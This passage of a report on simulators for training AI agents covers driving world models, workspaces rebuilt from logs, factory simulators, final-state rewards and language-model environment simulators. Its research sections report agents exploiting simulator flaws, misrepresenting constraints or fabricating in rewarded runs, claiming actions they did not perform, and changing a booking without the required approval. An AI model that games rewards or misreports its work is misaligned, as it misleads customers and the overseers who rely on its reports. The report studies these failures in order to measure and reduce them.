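The network learns to plan from human driving, so without the anchor it would have the same fault as a policy that only copies people. Goff and colleagues demonstrate this by shifting the simulated car half a metre to the left. When the world model is given the car's later position, its images and plans converge on that position. The policy in the car receives only past information, and it is trained to match the action that the world model selected using the later position.

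A world model only approximates the camera movement the engineers request, whereas a reprojective simulator reproduces it exactly. The world model's errors can also build up, as they do in a language world model. The engineers limit this by adding noise to the images during training, so that the network learns to continue from imperfect ones, and by simulating at most seven seconds at a time. The world model is also far slower than Pensieve's simulator. One graphics processor generates about 12 images per second, enough for a little over two seconds of driving.

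The company introduced the new simulator in stages. In version 0.10, the world model supplied the correct actions, but the images still came from the reprojective simulator. The engineers also passed those images through a compressor during training to check that the lost detail would not harm the policy. Before the final switch, they had to change the artificial disturbances, such as steering lag and braking errors, added to make the policy robust. This was because, according to *openpilot 0.10.3*, the world model required each simulated drive to begin undisturbed, whereas the old simulator could start with the car already off course. Version 0.11 was the first whose driving policy learned from both generated images and generated plans. In *comma.ai openpilot*, kvynlim dates that version to 17 March 2026.

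*openpilot 0.11* argues that a policy will not learn to exploit flaws in such a simulator as long as it is a smaller network than the world model. Size alone is a weak guarantee, since earlier policies could exploit warped images because the warping was easy to detect. A better reason for optimism is that the world model generates every image, whether the car is on the human's path or off it, so a clean image no longer shows that the car is in the correct position. But the images may still get worse as the car moves away from anything in the logs, and a policy could learn to exploit that too.

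### Tests in simulation and on the road

To test recovery, comma.ai moves the simulated car a metre to the left or right and lets the policy drive. Another test starts the car at various speeds on an empty highway and checks whether it settles at a sensible one. The 0.11 policy chose its speed more confidently than its predecessors. The test addresses the weakness that the 4-metre limit caused, but it takes place in simulation.

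For on-road evidence, the company looked at which mode drivers chose. In openpilot's Experimental mode, the trained policy controls both speed and steering. The default mode, Chill, leaves speed to a more conventional system that follows the car ahead. The new policy entered the nightly test version on 19 January 2026, and drivers using that version came to prefer Experimental mode. Version 0.11 had a higher share of driving in Experimental mode than any earlier version.

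This is evidence that the policy improved in ways drivers noticed, and it fits the reason for changing the simulator. But it is hard to interpret because nobody assigned the versions at random, and people who install nightly versions are probably more enthusiastic about new features than other drivers. It also cannot be used to measure a sim-to-real gap, because how often drivers switch a mode on cannot be measured in a simulator without a driver.

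Drivers' preferences also provide little information about rare, dangerous situations. For version 0.10, comma.ai worked on recognising a stopped car ahead. It found that its training had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames for this task and reduced that to 52%. It then tested the result in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator, using 25 scenes in which the car approached a stopped vehicle at various speeds.

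In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars with comma.ai devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes killed three people and injured 11 others, and that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices. NHTSA's early review suggests that comma.ai's openpilot software may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

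The crashes are not evidence that simulator training failed. The investigation is preliminary, and Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) notes that the regulator has not yet established which hardware and software each car was running. One of the two fatal crashes involved a version that outsiders had modified, and happened in February, before the release of 0.11. If a car was in Chill mode, the conventional system may have been controlling its speed.

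### When other road users do not react

Both of comma.ai's simulators start with recorded traffic that was responding to another driver. In the reprojective simulator, other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. The same assumption distorted the streaming simulators. In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) call such a world "on rails", meaning that the policy's actions move only its own car.

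Their method shows why researchers find the assumption attractive. A log gives the positions of the car, the traffic, the lanes and the signals at each moment. A small model of the car predicts where a given combination of steering, throttle and braking will take it. Because everything else is already known, a computer can start at the end of the log and work backwards, calculating

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r_t(s, a) + γ·V_{t+1}(T(s, a)) ].

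Here s is the car's position, direction and speed, a is an action, r is the reward, T is the model of the car, and γ gives later rewards less weight. V is the best total reward the car can still collect from that point. Chen and colleagues divide the area around the car into a grid of 96 by 96 squares, with four speeds and five directions. Each recorded moment therefore yields values for 184,320 situations, including ones just before a crash, which no real car had to enter. A policy that receives only camera images and the car's speed then learns to choose actions with high values.

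Chen and colleagues say that the assumption that other traffic doesn't react to the policy's car is false, but argue that the policy still learns useful lessons from it. In CARLA, where other cars do react, their policy scored 25% higher than the previous leader while using a fortieth of the training data. It also did better than policies trained with a model of the entire world, including the traffic. These results show that a policy trained under this assumption can cope with traffic that reacts, but not how it would cope with human drivers, since CARLA's traffic is simulated.

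The assumption does little harm when the car's actions would not have changed what happened around it. A traffic light on a timer changes on schedule, and a driver ahead seldom responds to a small change in the distance to the car behind. Other road users also have little reason to react when a car drifts 20 cm within its lane and corrects itself. The reprojective simulator's short range therefore makes both its images and its traffic more believable.

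Merging is different because it depends on how the other driver reacts. Suppose a policy joins a highway at 25 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30. A human driver in the car behind would normally slow down. In the simulator, a car that only replays its recorded path keeps its speed and hits the policy's car after four seconds unless the policy accelerates. A policy trained on many such scenes would learn to wait for unnecessarily large gaps.

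Replaying recorded traffic can also make a policy too incautious. If the recorded human was merging and the driver behind slowed down to let them in, the replayed car slows down even when the policy hesitates or arrives late. The policy then learns that gaps open regardless of what it does, which is more dangerous than excessive caution. As in streaming, the direction of the error depends on who was acting when the log was made.

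A world model can in principle do better, because it generates the other cars and is trained on videos full of drivers reacting to one another. Future anchoring partly reduces this advantage. Goff and colleagues show generated scenes in which a traffic light turns green because the car in the recording later drove on. The anchor probably affects traffic similarly. If a driver gave way in the recording, the model has to produce a scene that ends with that driver having given way, whatever the policy did in between.

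### Other companies' simulators in 2026

Several larger companies now describe similar systems. Their announcements show that the method is spreading, but not how well simulated results match real driving.

NVIDIA offers both kinds of simulator. One reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* says this kind is limited by what the original cameras captured. OmniDreams generates the images instead, so NVIDIA says it can show a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight on. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* also covers AlpaGym, a framework for reinforcement learning in simulated scenes, including ones built from real fleet driving. Unlike comma.ai's policy, one trained this way does not have to stay close to a human's path. It can learn whatever behaviour scores best, which gives it more opportunity to exploit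 errors in the simulated images or traffic.

The electronics and car maker Xiaomi trained its World Model 2.0 on 12.6 million video clips, according to IT之家's November 2026 report *全新实景视图特斯拉 FSD v15 不再独有，小米汽车世界模型 2.0 实时渲染能力公开*. The company has used the model to produce more than 200,000 synthetic clips for training the networks that recognise objects on the road. Xiaomi also recreates real accidents in simulation and uses them to improve its driving software.

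*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a learned simulator that responds to driving commands. Waymo intends to use it, among other things, to test whether its driving system could safely have driven more confidently in a situation where it gave way. The answer depends heavily on what the other driver would have done, so it is only as reliable as the simulated reaction. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That record is evidence about the driving system as a whole and does not show how accurate the simulator is.

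Simulating reactive traffic remains an unsolved problem in these simulators. 界面新闻's *千里科技发布BehaviorWorldGen框架，提升自动驾驶仿真交互能力* (2026) reports that surrounding vehicles in existing learned simulators have difficulty responding to what the simulated car does. The Chinese company Qianli Technology introduced BehaviorWorldGen in September 2026 to address this.

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, avoid recorded traffic altogether by training driving agents through self-play on CARLA's maps, where the other cars are agents that react too. These agents come close to the best published results on standard route-planning benchmarks without having trained on the benchmarks' scenes. Self-play removes the problem of replayed drivers who cannot respond, but the agents learn to negotiate with copies of themselves, and people may drive differently.

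## Runnable environments rebuilt from command and event logs

Driving simulators have to predict how other people would react. Computers are easier to reproduce in this respect because software follows its code, so a rebuilt environment can produce results by running real code on the recovered files. Trace2Env instead uses a language model to predict the results without running anything.

Recovering the files is hard because a log contains only what the old agent looked at or changed. Wu and colleagues tackled this problem in Terminal-Universe (September 2026), where they turned logs of command-line agents into 37,273 usable workspaces and used these to produce training data for another model. The logs came from six public collections of agent runs, so no operator was retraining its own product. They tested the trained model on benchmarks, not in live use.

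### From a log to a workspace

Suppose an engineer at the refund shop asks a coding agent to fix a script that lists overdue refunds. The log shows five steps:

1. The agent lists the folder, which contains report.py, rules.yaml and a data folder.
2. It reads report.py.
3. It changes line 12 of report.py.
4. It creates a test file.
5. It runs the script, which prints 42 overdue refunds.

Deterministic replay, the first stage of rebuilding, recovers report.py as it stood at step 2. It leaves out the edit and the test file because they belong to the old agent's solution. The agent never opened rules.yaml or the data, so replay cannot restore them, and the script won't run without them.

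A completion agent then supplies what is missing. It receives the original request, the partial workspace, a list of files and instructions to make the task solvable without solving it. For the refund script, it might write a table of made-up orders and a rules file with a 30-day deadline.

Completion increased the average number of files in workspaces from terminal logs from 2.9 after replay to 22.4. At least half of these workspaces contained no source code before completion, partly because replay had left out everything the old agent wrote. The agent that rejects workspaces with too little context accepted 40.2% of them after replay alone and 93.5% after completion. For workspaces from logs of work on existing software projects, it accepted 20.1% and 77.1%.

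### New tasks and hidden tests

Besides recovering the original request, Wu and colleagues have an agent inspect the files and propose new tasks. Some span two workspaces, so the solver has to add a feature to one project by studying another that already has it. Others continue for up to six further rounds, in which a simulated user adds requirements or complains about what doesn't work.

For the new single-workspace and two-workspace tasks, a verifier agent writes up to 18 hidden tests before anyone attempts a solution. It must run them on the untouched workspace. At least one test of the missing feature has to fail, which shows that the task isn't already solved, and the tests of existing behaviour have to pass. For example, if the task is to add a date filter to the refund script, the filter test should fail and the test of the ordinary report should pass.

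A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, then attempts each task by running real commands in the workspace. It passed all the tests on 72.3% of the single-workspace tasks and 49.2% of the two-workspace ones. Wu and colleagues keep the attempts that pass and train a smaller model to imitate them. For the longer sessions, they also keep failures that Qwen3.7-Max later repaired.

Qwen3.7-Max also writes the missing files, the tasks and the tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the model misinterprets a task, its solution and tests may contain the same mistake.

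### Solving tasks afresh compared with imitating the logs

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using the logs by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 35,800 examples for each. One version learned to imitate the logged runs. The other learned to imitate new attempts at the recovered tasks, which Qwen3.7-Max made in the rebuilt workspaces. The researchers did not use tests to filter the new attempts, so selection of the best ones cannot explain the result.

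They scored both versions on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks written by experts. Claude Code and Terminus2 are programs that connect a model to the terminal.

| Training data | Claude Code | Terminus2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Logged runs | 33.0% | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| New attempts at the recovered tasks | 51.3% | 52.9% | 52.1% |

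Training the model to imitate the logs lowered its score by ten points, probably because the logged agents performed worse than the model already did. Training it to imitate the new attempts raised its score by five points. The new attempts came from a stronger model than the logged runs did, which probably explains some of the 15-point difference, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the rebuilt workspaces.

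A second comparison kept the teacher the same. With Terminus2, training on attempts made in workspaces rebuilt by replay alone gave 48.7%, compared with 52.9% when completion was added. When files were missing, Qwen3.7-Max often repaired the workspace before starting the task, so some training examples taught repair work instead of the task itself.

The full training set, which contained 31,977 examples from the new tasks, raised the Terminus2 score to 58.1%. On EvoCode-Bench v2, which gives an agent a series of requests on the same project, the main score rose from 6.3% to 20.1%. That score counts only the requests an agent completes before its first failure.

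Doubling the number of workspaces raised the Terminal-Bench score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while doubling the tasks or solutions per workspace added less than a point. Filtering with the hidden tests made almost no difference on single-workspace tasks (56.4% against 56.0%) and a somewhat larger one on two-workspace tasks (55.4% against 53.2%). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

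Terminal-Bench's tasks do not come from the rebuilt workspaces, so the gains can't come only from learning to exploit flaws in those workspaces. But the gains don't measure a sim-to-real gap, because Wu and colleagues report no paired scores from the rebuilt and real workspaces.

### What a command log cannot restore

Unread files are the most obvious loss. A log may also contain only part of a file or truncated command output. Wu and colleagues note that external network resources and hidden system dependencies leave no direct trace either. Their containers have internet access, so an agent can download missing packages. But if the refund script calls the shop's internal payment service, the log contains at most the replies to the old agent's requests, and a new agent may send different ones.

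Permissions appear in a log only when a command succeeds or the system refuses it. If the old agent never tried to open a payroll folder, the log doesn't show whether it had access. If the rebuilt workspace leaves every file open, an agent trained there may learn to change files freely. On the real system, some of those changes would fail, and others might succeed when they shouldn't.

Errors caused by the passage of time are harder to notice. A script that lists refunds more than 30 days late will give a different answer in September than it did in March, even with the same files. The completion agent may also download a newer version of a package than the logged run used. Wu and colleagues use a standard Ubuntu 24.04 container for every workspace and say this may make tasks with specialised dependencies less faithful.

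Invented files can mislead training when they remove what made the original task difficult. Suppose the refund script failed because someone had misspelled a setting in rules.yaml, which the old agent never opened. The completion agent has instructions to write realistic, consistent files, so it would probably spell the setting correctly and remove the cause of the fault. A model that attempts the task may then rewrite report.py instead, and recovered tasks have no hidden tests to reject that change. The smaller model would learn to edit code when it should have checked the settings.

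A completion agent writes files that look typical, so an agent trained on them may learn to rely on tidy names and working defaults that the operator's real systems lack.

Wu and colleagues inspected 30 completed workspaces by hand. Eight contained substantial files that the task didn't need, and none contained the solution. This shows that the completion agent usually followed its instructions, but it doesn't show whether the agent guessed correctly. Many of the original repositories for the software-project logs are public, so someone could compare the rebuilt files with the real ones, but the researchers report no such comparison.

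Completion still improved the benchmark score, so plausible files seem good enough to teach general command-line skills. They are a weaker basis for retraining an agent that works with one company's systems, where whether an action is correct may depend on the details of a rules file.

### A factory simulator written from event logs

Factories instead keep event logs that record when a job was scheduled on a machine and when the machine started and finished it. A discrete-event simulator uses this kind of information to jump from one event to the next without calculating what happens in between.

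*From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (Reider, Döring and colleagues, 2026) presents GenAI4SimPy, a group of agents that write such a simulator in Python. The agents use a 27-billion-parameter model that a company can run on its own hardware. They first identify what each column of the log means. They then infer the machines and each product's route between them, fit probability distributions to the processing times, breakdowns and arrivals, and write and debug the code.

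The researchers tested the system on a public log from a small Fischertechnik smart factory with two connected shop floors. They generated a separate simulator for each of three recording periods, which lasted roughly one to one and a half hours. They ran each simulator 30 times and compared its average results with the log it came from.

| Error | Period A (18 jobs) | Period B (38 jobs) | Period C (37 jobs) |
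|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of single activities | 11.8% | about 7% | 5.1% |
| Failure rate | +1.5% | +7.6% | −3.0% |
| Jobs completed | +500% | −3.3% | +0.5% |
| Average time to complete a job | −2.8% | +6.3% | −38.7% |

The simulator's error on single activities averaged 7.9%, but its results for the whole factory were much less reliable. In period A, it completed all 18 jobs, while the real factory completed only three. The agents had shortened the gaps between arrivals by a quarter without good reason and included jobs that the recording cut off before they finished. In period B, the average error was small, but the runs varied widely and missed the real number of completed jobs by about 32% on average.

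The −38.7% error in period C comes mostly from a flawed comparison. The real figure covers all 37 jobs, including 24 that were unfinished when the recording stopped, while the simulated figure covers only completed jobs. The error is therefore poor evidence that the simulated factory was too fast.

The agents also made mistakes about the order of the work. Because some jobs were cut off, the agents treated certain steps as optional when they always happen. In three workflows, they also reversed two steps whose timestamps were almost identical. Such mistakes change which jobs need the same machine at the same time, and they can't be found by checking how long each activity takes. Reider and colleagues estimate that fixing these problems would take fewer than 30 lines of changes per simulator.

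### How accurate parts make an inaccurate whole

Small errors in processing times can also grow, because jobs have to wait for one another. Consider one machine with random arrivals and random processing times. In the standard queueing model, the average time that a job spends there, including the wait, is

W = s / (1 − s/a),

where s is the average processing time and a is the average gap between arrivals. The ratio s/a is the share of the time that the machine is busy.

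If a job takes 54 seconds and one arrives every 60 seconds, the machine is busy 90% of the time, and the average job spends nine minutes there. If a simulator sets the processing time 5% too low, at 51.3 seconds, it predicts 5.9 minutes, which is 34% too short. If jobs arrived only every three minutes, the same 5% error would shorten the predicted time by 7%.

Reider and colleagues did not train a policy in their simulator, but the example shows what could happen if someone did. Suppose a scheduling agent has to accept as many jobs as possible while keeping the average time at nine minutes. In the faulty simulator, it would learn to accept a job every 56.7 seconds, but at that rate the average time on the real machine would be about 19 minutes. The agent's goal leads it to keep the machine busier, which is when the simulator's error matters most.

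Reider and colleagues recommend adjusting arrivals and routes until the simulator reproduces overall figures such as the number of completed jobs. This check would have exposed the error in period A immediately. However, it tests the simulator only at the pace recorded in the log, and a new policy may run the factory faster.

### Rewards computed from the final state

When an environment runs as software, engineers can check what an agent did, not just what it claimed to have done. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that tells a traveller it has added a request for a quiet room, when the booking's special requests field is still empty. A check of the database would catch this failure, which someone grading only the conversation might miss.

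ThinkingBox is Microsoft's environment for such checks. It gives an agent tools connected to a database, a set of company rules and a simulated user to talk to. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct final state for the task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the reward as

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m,

where each check c is 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if it doesn't. One failed check therefore makes the whole reward 0. The agent can take any route to the correct state, but it fails if it changes the wrong customer's record, opens a duplicate ticket or leaves out a required update.

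Uber's AgenticAI-Supervisor uses similar rewards for a customer-service agent. It compares the final state with a prepared answer (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Evaluation*). It also counts records before and after each run to catch an agent that earns its reward by creating records it shouldn't.

Li and colleagues based their tasks on patterns in confidential cases from real companies but invented the companies, customers and database records. Uber's environment uses mock databases and synthetic scenarios. Neither environment replays real logs. Keeta's simulated business system is closer to the full loop because it is part of a process that starts with logged failures.

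### What final-state checks miss

An agent can leave the database in the correct state and still mislead the customer. In ThinkingBox, 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks have no check on the agent's final message. A refund agent could pay the right amount, tell the customer to expect it a month later than it will arrive, and still receive full marks.

Arora and colleagues found this kind of problem was common when they rewarded outcomes alone. Agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of rewarded runs, and about 3.8% of runs contained fabrication. The researchers don't say how many runs they examined, so these figures are hard to generalise. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour accompanies a reward, so training on such runs could make misleading statements more common. Uber's system therefore also compares factual claims in the agent's reply with the information its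 tools returned.

Final-state checks can also miss actions that leave the database unchanged, such as looking up another customer's private details. They do not suit cases with several reasonable outcomes, which Li and colleagues excluded because each of their tasks needs one correct final state.

Adding rewards for good working habits can create a different mismatch. Uber's system penalises an agent for repeating a successful lookup with the same inputs. A second lookup is often wasteful in a mock database that only the agent can change, but a colleague or the customer may change a live record between lookups, so checking again before paying a refund may be wise.

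### Training on final-state rewards

Microsoft has also used ThinkingBox for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks outside the benchmark. The model attempted each task eight times, and the training algorithm strengthened the choices made in attempts that scored above the average for that task. This works only if some attempts succeed and others fail, so the researchers selected tasks on which the original model had mixed results.

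They then ran the model 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks. Training raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks it completed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it completed at least once fell slightly from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026). Training mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

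*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which requires a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. A reward based on customer satisfaction might have encouraged the model to make the change anyway.

These results come from the same kind of simulated environment as the training. The Microsoft team described the benchmark as a test on a different distribution of tasks, but PyTorchKR points out that the project's own documentation says it is not one and that the tasks come from the same business areas. The simulated users also always cooperate and never change their minds. The improvement therefore shows that the model learned more than how to do its 187 training tasks, but it doesn't show how the model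 would do with a real company's records and customers.

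## Language models that play the environment

When an operator has logs of a system it cannot copy or run, such as a supplier's booking software, a language world model can stand in for that system. The main danger is that the model predicts something false and then stays consistent with it, so the agent finishes a task in simulation that it would have failed on the real system.

Researchers have measured this danger by repeating simulated actions in the original environment, and have also trained agents against language models that simulate the environment. In these studies, the real environment is a benchmark's own software or a live search engine. None of the studies retrains a company's deployed agent and tests it on customers.

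### How Trace2Env turns logs into a worldbook

In Trace2Env, which Long and colleagues released in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the logs once to compile the simulator's reference book, called a worldbook. It has four parts:

- Schemas list the actions an agent can take and the facts the simulator can keep track of. For a terminal, these facts include the files, the installed programs and the current folder.
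- Evidence consists of recorded actions with the exact responses they received.
- Induced rules generalise from several recordings, for example that a certain command fails if the file doesn't exist.
- Provenance links each rule back to the runs and steps that support it.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposes rules and then searches the recordings for counterexamples. Trace2Env applies only the rules that pass this check. The terminal worldbook came from 20 runs with 334 steps, and only three of its 12 candidate rules passed. The simulator therefore depends heavily on the recorded evidence and on what the language model already knows about terminals.

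### Deleting a file and then trying to read it

In the earlier example, an agent deletes report.txt in a terminal. Trace2Env searches the worldbook for similar actions and might find an entry recording that another agent deleted old.log and the terminal printed nothing. An applicability gate labels each entry as supporting, uncertain or format-only. For a terminal, the label depends on whether the entry shares file names and similar details with the current run. A format-only entry can show what a successful deletion looks like, but it can't show that old.log exists in this run.

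A language model then reads these entries along with two records of the current run. The episode state lists what is true now, including that report.txt exists, and the memory holds the earlier actions and responses. The model proposes a response, which here is just a new command prompt, and a state change that removes report.txt.

Trace2Env's validation gate tries the model's proposed change on a copy of the state. It checks that the schema allows the change, that any rule the model relied on produces it, and that the result breaks no known constraint. If the proposal passes, Trace2Env updates the state and memory and sends the response to the agent.

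Several steps later, the agent runs "cat report.txt". The state no longer lists the file, but Trace2Env treats a missing entry as unknown, since neither the logs nor the current run shows every file on the system. The memory contains the deletion, so the model can return the correct error.

The validation gate can catch a change that contradicts the worldbook, but not one that fits the worldbook and is wrong about the real system. When the gate rejects a change, Trace2Env by default leaves the state as it was but still sends the proposed response, so an agent could read that a file has moved when the simulator's state still has it in the old location. A stricter setting rejects the whole step.

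### What the worldbook adds to single predictions

Long and colleagues first tested Trace2Env's predictions of single responses in seven environments. GPT-5.2 scored each prediction against the real response. Trace2Env averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 69.5 for the same model given only a description of the environment and the history.

The benefit depended on what the logs covered. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the worldbook added 17.9 points on terminal tasks that also appeared in the logs, compared with 3.7 on other tasks. On Android, with the same model, Trace2Env beat the plain prompt by 7.3 points for apps that appeared in the logs and did slightly worse than it for apps that didn't. With a DeepSeek model, Trace2Env also improved results for unseen apps, but much less than for familiar ones.

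Each terminal response at this accuracy took five model calls and cost about $0.19, compared with $0.04 for the plain prompt. At that price, 10,000 training runs of 20 steps each would cost about $37,000.

### The consistency ratio

Good single predictions don't guarantee that a whole simulated run would work in reality. *From Word to World* (2025) introduced a more direct test. An agent attempts each task once in the real environment and once in the simulator. The researchers then replay the simulated run's actions in the real environment and calculate

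consistency ratio = success on replay / ordinary real success.

Long and colleagues ran this test on 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as putting an object on a table, and 40 from SciWorld, a text game about science experiments.

| Game and simulator | Real success | Simulated success | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
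| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In ALFWorld, the plainly prompted simulator overstated the agent's real success rate by only 4 points, but almost none of the simulated successes were real. Trace2Env understated the real rate by 5 points, so the two simulators look about equally accurate if judged only by the ordinary sim-to-real gap. The scores are close only because the agent reaches them by different actions.

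In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. While carrying one of them, it typed "put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1", a command the game doesn't accept. The real game returns "Nothing happens", but the plain simulator reported that the box was on the table. The agent then picked up another box, which it could not have done in the real game because its hands would still have been full. It put that box down in the same way, and the simulator reported success.

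Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen and kept listing the box as carried. The agent checked its inventory, asked for help and learned that the right command was "move". It then completed the task, and the same actions worked in the real game.

If the agent often began with "put", this one error in the simulator could account for much of the plain simulator's 3%, although Long and colleagues don't count how often that happened. The 3% also doesn't predict how the agent would do if released, because the agent can't react to the real responses during a replay. When it plays the actual game, it notices its mistakes and succeeds 93% of the time. The error is more dangerous in training, because a simulator that accepts "put" would reward the agent for using it.

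Long and colleagues built the ALFWorld worldbook from 40 successful runs, leaving out failed ones. The successful runs evidently still contained some rejected commands, because the worldbook includes rules for them. The SciWorld logs were 30 known solutions to measurement tasks, which probably contained fewer mistakes to learn from. This may be one reason Trace2Env did worse there. Its advantage over the plain prompt in SciWorld was also only six tasks.

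Long and colleagues did not train a policy in either simulator, so these results don't show how an agent optimised in one would do.

### Measuring whether the agent would make the same choice

An overall ratio can hide disagreements about individual tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, tested agents in WebShop, a benchmark in which an agent must buy a product that matches a description. The model Qwen3-8B completed 29 of 200 tasks in the real WebShop, and 24 of its simulated runs succeeded on replay, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.83. But only ten tasks were in both groups.

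Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks completed in the real environment that also succeed on replay. In this example it is 10/29, or 0.34. Unlike the ordinary ratio, it can't exceed 1. With one simulator, GPT-4o completed 38 tasks in the real shop and 40 on replay, an ordinary ratio of 1.05. Huang and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the simulator is over-optimistic.

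They also show that resemblance to the real text is a poor guide to whether a simulated page is useful to the agent. They altered recorded pages by removing either irrelevant content or the one item the agent needed next. Pages missing the needed item scored 0.96 on a standard measure of word overlap, because deleting one item changes few words, while pages missing irrelevant content scored 0.80. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred the pages without the needed item. Similarly, a simulated order record that omits "delivered to neighbour" could match the real record almost word for word and still lead a refund agent to the wrong decision.

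Their alternative is to train the simulator on the reward

R = −|ℓ(a | predicted page) − ℓ(a | real page)|,

where a is the next action in the log and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference model gives to that action. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the action is equally likely on both pages. The simulator loses reward for hiding what the agent needs, and also for making the right action too obvious.

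In WebShop, this training raised Qwen3-8B's pairwise ratio from 0.34 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.76 to 0.84, while GPT-5's barely changed. The effect on false successes was larger. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the very small model Qwen3-0.6B completed none of 200 tasks in the actual game, but the original simulator counted 85 as completed and the retrained simulator counted 19. GPT-5 had no false successes with either simulator.

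A simulator can therefore inflate the scores of weak agents much more than those of strong ones. Both simulators still ranked agents in roughly the right order, but the bias matters particularly for training, which often starts with a weak policy. That policy may get many of its first rewards for actions that would fail in the real environment.

Huang and colleagues trained the simulator but did not update the agents' weights. They found that letting Qwen3-8B simulate several possible actions before choosing one raised its success rate in the real WebShop from 14.5% to 24.0% with the original simulator and to 25.5% with the retrained one. Most of the gain came from looking ahead, which helped even with the less faithful original simulator.

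### Simia's simulated conversations

Several groups have trained agents on a language model's predictions and tested them in the original benchmark. Li, Inan and colleagues presented two such methods, under the name Simia, in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (November 2025).

The first, Simia-SFT, uses supervised learning. It starts with existing agent runs and filters out those that are incomplete or illogical. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one of the remaining runs, the list of tools and the rules, and writes an entire new run in a single pass, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' responses. A program repairs formatting errors and removes runs that use tools that don't exist. A smaller model then learns to imitate the agent's part.

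Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 customer service runs into 90,000. The original runs came from an earlier synthetic dataset, not from a company's customers.

The second method, Simia-RL, uses reinforcement learning. After each step by the agent being trained, o4-mini supplies the environment's response. If the agent looks up an order that appears in a reference conversation, o4-mini reuses the recorded result. Otherwise, it generates a plausible one. When the conversation ends, o4-mini scores the whole conversation with a reward of 1 or 0.

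Li and colleagues tested the trained agents on τ²-bench, which covers airline and retail customer service. Its tools and databases run as ordinary software, but GPT-4.1 plays the customer, so the scores don't measure how well the agents would serve human customers.

| Model | Original | After Simia-SFT | After Simia-RL as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
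| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.9% | 58.9% | not reported |

GPT-4o scored 54.2% and GPT-5 67.6% on the same test. All these models are now well behind the best, but the comparison between training methods is still useful. Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added only two or three points.

Both the quantity of simulated data and the choice of simulator affected the score. Qwen3-8B scored 35.7% after training on the 5,000 original runs and 49.3% after training on the 90,000 simulated ones. In a smaller comparison with 15,000 runs each, training on conversations written by GPT-5 gave a retail score of 40.2%, compared with 28.7% for those written by o4-mini.

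Reinforcement learning worked better in simulation than in the real environment on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. On tasks that use three applications, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.3% before reinforcement learning, 28.6% after training in the real environment and 34.5% after training in the simulated one. Li and colleagues suggest this is because o4-mini, which simulated the environment, gave more helpful error messages. In their example, the real calendar returns a fixed failure message, while o4-mini returns one explaining that the proposed meeting overlaps with a lunch break.

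This result is weaker evidence for simulation without access to the real system than it first appears. The paper presents Simia as needing no data from the test environment, but the prompt for the OfficeBench simulator contains the data for each task, including the real calendar.

### When one model is both environment and judge

Simia-RL uses one model to generate both responses and rewards, which creates a problem that better error messages can't solve. Suppose a shop's refund tool rejects any request without a reason code, but the simulating model lacks this rule. It accepts an incomplete request and reports that the refund went through. When it scores the conversation at the end, it gives full reward because the transcript shows a refund and the model still lacks the rule it would need to catch the error.

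An independent check could reduce the false rewards caused by simulator errors. If the simulator wrongly accepts 10% of requests and the check catches 80% of those errors, only 2% of requests earn a false reward. A judge that makes the same errors as the simulator would let nearly all of the 10% through. Using a different model as the judge may help only a little if its input is the same conversation, including the simulator's false responses.

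As a precaution, Li and colleagues told o4-mini not to accept an agent's claim that it had finished an office task, and to give no reward in customer service if the agent broke a rule or formatted a tool call incorrectly. These checks work well when the written rules and the conversation contain everything the judge needs, but they can't detect a mistake about how the real tool behaves.

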